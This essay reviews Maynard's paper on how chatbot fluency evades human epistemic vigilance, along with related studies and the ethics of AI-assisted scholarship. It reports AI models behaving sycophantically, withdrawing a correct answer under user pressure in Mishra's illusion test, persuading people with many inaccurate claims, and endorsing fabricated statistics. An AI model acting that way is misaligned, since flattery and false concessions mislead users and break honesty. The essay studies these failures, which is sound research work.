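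Fourie followed Maynard in using AI to write about AI, and disclosed more. He used three Claude models and OpenAI's Codex to map the literature, derive mathematical results, and draft and revise the text. He then had Claude and Codex audit the formal results and sent the manuscript to an AI review service. He says he compared the cited claims with their sources and verified the formal results analytically and numerically, whereas Maynard made a general statement that he had verified everything.

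Fourie worries about what happens when everyone works like this. Polished prose used to be some indication of careful research, but it becomes a weaker one when anybody can generate it. A field may also ask a narrower range of questions if its members all start from the same models' suggestions. Neither problem is visible in a single paper, however well its author checks it, and a disclosure statement can't solve them.

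In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship* (2026), Cohen warns that academics who lean too heavily on AI risk becoming "paper-thin", and compares them to nineteenth-century scholars who wrote about the world without deeply engaging with it. The risk is greatest in subjects where researchers learn by working in archives or doing fieldwork. It is smaller for a conceptual paper like Maynard's, which draws on other people's publications, provided that he read them and didn't rely on Claude's summaries.

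Using AI on a co-authored paper raises the question of whether every author consents to it. In October 2025, Maynard wrote about PhD students whose advisors insist on using AI in ways that put the students in a difficult position. A senior scholar may be comfortable defending a paper that Claude helped draft, but a student co-author has less experience spotting errors and more to lose if someone finds one.

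## What the AI-assisted paper argues about trusting AI text

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, the paper Maynard wrote with Claude's help, starts from a theory of how people decide what to believe. In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that people exercise epistemic vigilance, which means that as they listen or read, they mentally check for reasons to doubt what others tell them. Some checks concern the speaker, such as whether she knows the subject, means well and has been right before. Others concern the message, such as whether it sounds hesitant and whether it fits what the listener already knows.

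Maynard stresses that these checks are lopsided. People look for reasons to doubt, because examining every statement for reasons to believe it would take far too much effort. If they find none, they provisionally accept what they hear, so they may come to believe a source simply because nothing about it triggers the checks.

### Honest non-signals

Someone who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually spent a long time thinking about it. Someone who patiently helps a stranger gives up time to do so, and a person with nothing to gain has less reason to mislead. These traits are informative in people partly because they require effort or sacrifice. A language model produces fluent, helpful text on almost any subject with almost none of either, and it has no interests of its own in the human sense. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because the model really is fluent and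 helpful, but these traits do not indicate the knowledge or goodwill they would in a person.

This explains the Trojan horse in his title. Unlike the Greeks' horse, Maynard's has nothing hidden in it. The guards let it in because it looks exactly as a gift should.

Advertisers also make confident claims with little effort, and people have learned to discount them. Maynard gives several reasons they may not discount a chatbot's claims the same way. Everyone knows that any company can call its product the best, whereas a chatbot's technical explanation looks like an expert's work. The advertiser obviously wants a sale, while the chatbot has no visible stake in whether the user believes it. It also answers the user's particular question, which would take a person some attention.

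The claim that readers can't see how little effort a text took is doubtful for people who know they are using a chatbot, since they can watch it write a page in seconds. Maynard's argument applies to them only if fluent text still influences people who know how little effort it took. He cites Fazio and colleagues, who found in 2015 that statements that were easy to process seemed truer even to people whose knowledge contradicted them. This finding makes his view plausible, but it doesn't show how people respond to a chatbot.

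Maynard also argues that a perfectly accurate and well-meant model could still be a risk, because users who stop evaluating its answers may carry the habit over to less reliable models. He accepts that trusting a chatbot can be beneficial, for example for a patient with no doctor nearby. This part of the argument depends on the habit spreading, since otherwise it would be sensible to trust an accurate source, but he has no direct evidence that it spreads.

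### The four mechanisms

Maynard proposes four ways a chatbot might get past people's vigilance, and says there may be others. One is fluency without understanding. A model writes false claims in the same polished prose as true ones, as Deep Research did when it described clinical trials that never took place. In an experiment reported in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), users who saw no added signals about the text gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with Maynard's argument, but a fluent human writer might have fooled the same readers just as often.

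Another mechanism is apparent competence without stakes. Maynard gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "that's outside my specialty, you should see a cardiologist". The admission makes the doctor's other advice more credible, and a doctor who bluffed would risk their reputation. A chatbot may sound equally sure whether its training covered the subject well or barely at all, and it faces no consequences for being wrong. Maynard thinks users may respond to its warm, confident tone as they would to a person's, even though they know it is a machine. He suggests testing whether explicit statements of a model's limits would help.

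People can also ask the AI to judge a source for them, as when a student asks ChatGPT whether a paper is trustworthy. The tests in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) suggest that AI models may judge badly. Six models could detect fabricated statistics in isolation, but when they had to combine several sources, they endorsed sources containing such statistics, even after flagging the fabrication in their own reasoning. The way a source presented its methodology influenced them, depending on whether other sources agreed with it. A scholar who delegates the judgment may therefore be relying on an AI that is also swayed by polished presentation.

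The last mechanism is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which models learn in training. Developers adjust a model to produce more of the kinds of answers people rate highly, and people often prefer agreement. Maynard cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters and the automated reward models used in training sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Users may miss this flattery because the model lacks the motive that can give a human flatterer away.

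Some evidence suggests that users do miss it. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as biased. If so, users may be most confident that a chatbot is neutral when it is flattering them.

### Mishra's altered illusion

Mishra's test with an altered Ebbinghaus illusion shows what giving way looks like. In the original illusion, two circles of the same size look different because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Mishra made one of the central circles actually larger. Older models confidently said the two were equal, apparently because the picture resembled the familiar illusion. Claude correctly said that one was larger.

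Mishra then asked, "Are you sure? Isn't this the Ebbinghaus illusion?" Claude apologized and said the circles were the same size. Mishra knew this was wrong because he had drawn the picture. When a person backs down like this, the listener learns that the person has reconsidered and perhaps found a mistake. Mishra calls Claude's deference another honest non-signal because it carried no such information. A user who half-remembered the illusion would have been left with a false belief, and probably more confident in it than before.

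This is one exchange with one model, but *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) later tested other models. It compares how often GPT-6 models give way when the user is wrong and when the user is right. When a user kept pressing, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded 21% of the time if the user was wrong and 83% if the user was right. Under plain or identity-based pressure, those rates were 3% and 40%.

By these figures, a concession from this model is some evidence that the user was right. If a user's challenges are right half the time and the model concedes after persistent pressure, the chance that the user was right is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.21), or about 80%. With plain or identity-based pressure, it is about 93%. But if the user is right only one time in ten, a concession after persistent pressure still leaves about a 70% chance that the user was wrong. Mishra's point therefore holds in a weaker form, because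 a chatbot's apology is less reliable evidence of a mistake when the user has insisted.

### The persuasion study

Maynard opens his paper with experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. They instructed the models to argue for a position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

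Maynard wrongly writes that the AI messages changed attitudes more than "human-written equivalents". Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with AI to a control group and to 200-word messages also written by AI, not to human writers. GPT-4.5, for example, was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, but they didn't test this.

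The mistake matters because Maynard contrasts the result with Hugo Mercier's evidence that propaganda and advertising campaigns usually fail, and asks why AI might be different. But a nine-minute one-to-one conversation is very different from a poster or a broadcast. A well-informed person might have persuaded the participants just as effectively, in which case there would be nothing special about AI to explain.

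Maynard warns that the study measured short-term attitude changes in an experiment and does not directly test his hypothesis. He is slightly too cautious about the duration, since between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after one of the experiments.

The study also gives reasons to doubt that fluency was what persuaded people. All the models were presumably fluent, but they were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. The number of such claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experimental conditions. People who change their minds after hearing relevant facts may be evaluating the argument normally.

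They had little chance to check those facts, however, and 19% of the claims were rated more false than true in fact-checking. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use more information made it more persuasive but lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Maynard could reasonably extend his theory to cover this, since a person who can produce 25 relevant facts in a short conversation has probably studied the subject, while a model can easily produce that many and get many of them wrong.

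### Are experts more vulnerable?

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, and calls this the "intelligent user trap". They tend to use AI more, so they have more opportunities to absorb its mistakes. They may trust their ability to spot problems and so check less carefully. Some rely on AI so closely in their work that its suggestions start to feel like their own thoughts. They may also be better at rationalizing whatever the AI has led them to believe.

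He draws the last idea from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that people with better numerical skills were more politically polarized because they used those skills selectively to defend their preferred conclusions. But Kahan's participants were defending views they already cared about. A scholar has less reason to defend a suggestion Claude made ten minutes ago, unless it supports the scholar's own theory.

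Maynard also lists strong expertise among the conditions that should protect people, along with high stakes, explicit warnings, feedback on errors and comparison with other sources. The two positions are consistent only if expertise protects against just some mistakes. His example is a programmer who catches invented function names but doesn't notice that the AI has shaped which solutions they consider.

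Research published since January is mixed. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modeled a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still mislead that user. Good reasoning does not fully protect a user if the chatbot's agreement distorts the evidence. But the simulation shows only that an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, not that sophisticated people are more vulnerable than everyone else.

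Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites evidence against the stronger claim. Better-prepared users tend to use AI critically to extend their own work, while less-prepared ones drift toward handing over the whole task. Kubsch also offers a different explanation of how vigilance fails. In experiments, readers slow down when a statement contradicts what they know, even when instructed to ignore the contradiction. He concludes that the mental check always runs, and that vigilance fails when a confident tone leads readers to ignore its warning. On this account, knowledge helps because a reader who knows nothing about the subject gets no warning. However, a knowledgeable reader who passes on an AI's error can do more damage than a novice who checks, because the error then carries an expert's authority.

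Maynard calls for research on whether sophisticated users are less vigilant or better calibrated. A good experiment would give experts and non-experts the same drafts, some with false facts and others with accurate facts presented in a slanted way. Half the participants would work with a chatbot and half would receive the same material from a person. If Maynard is right, the experts should catch more of the false facts than the non-experts but adopt the slant at least as often. They should also adopt it more often from the chatbot than from the person. The researchers would also need to assign the amount of AI use at random, since experts who already use AI heavily might differ from other experts in many ways.

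### Learned caution and automation bias

One objection is that people could learn to distrust fluent chatbots, as they learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. Maynard accepts this possibility because he thinks vigilance is partly learned. The abstract on the paper's listing mentions only mechanisms that humans "evolved", but the paper says "evolved and learned".

People need feedback to learn, though, and many AI errors go unnoticed. The tools also keep changing. Someone who concluded from Mishra's test that models cannot recognize an altered illusion would have been wrong about Claude, which showed a weakness only when challenged. General habits, such as opening every cited source, are likely to stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular model's faults.

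Researchers have studied a similar problem, called automation bias, for decades. Pilots and doctors sometimes accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, even when checking would be easy. Maynard argues that his hypothesis is different because automation bias is a failure to check, whereas a chatbot may lead people to trust it the way they would trust a person.

Researchers could test this distinction by giving people identical advice, some of it bad, from a friendly chatbot and from a plain, non-conversational display. If people accept the bad advice equally often from both, automation bias is enough to explain it, but if they accept more from the chatbot, Maynard's account would add to the explanation. Kubsch treats the two subjects as closely related, and describes too little or too much vigilance as over-reliance or under-reliance seen from the human side.

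The older research also offers remedies, but their results are mixed. Explanations and confidence displays can reduce over-reliance, though Kubsch notes that they can also make people accept more wrong answers. Maynard is interested in "cognitive forcing", in which users must think about a problem before they see the AI's output. Fourie's rule that authors write their own account first applies much the same idea to scholarship.

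### Checking an AI draft

Reading a draft and waiting for something to look wrong is a poor way for a scholar to check it, because fluent text may not raise doubts. It is safer to list the claims and open the source for each one, including those that seem obviously right. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated, a fault that is relatively easy to find.

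Maynard's sentence about "human-written equivalents" is a harder case. The study exists, its size and number of models are correct, and the claim fits his argument, so a reader would have no reason to be suspicious. Finding the mistake requires opening the study and checking whether any group read human-written messages. Maynard says he verified every claim, and he knows well why that is difficult. The error could have come from him or from Claude, and scholars misdescribed studies long before chatbots existed, so the error is not evidence for his hypothesis.

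An author who asks an AI to help check sources should also avoid revealing the preferred answer. For example, "What did this study compare?" is better than "This study compared AI with human writers, didn't it?" The results in *Trust, but Don't Verify* suggest giving the model one source at a time, since the models were better at detecting fabricated statistics in isolation. A model's agreement that a citation is sound may be no more informative than its apology, so the author still has to read the relevant passage.
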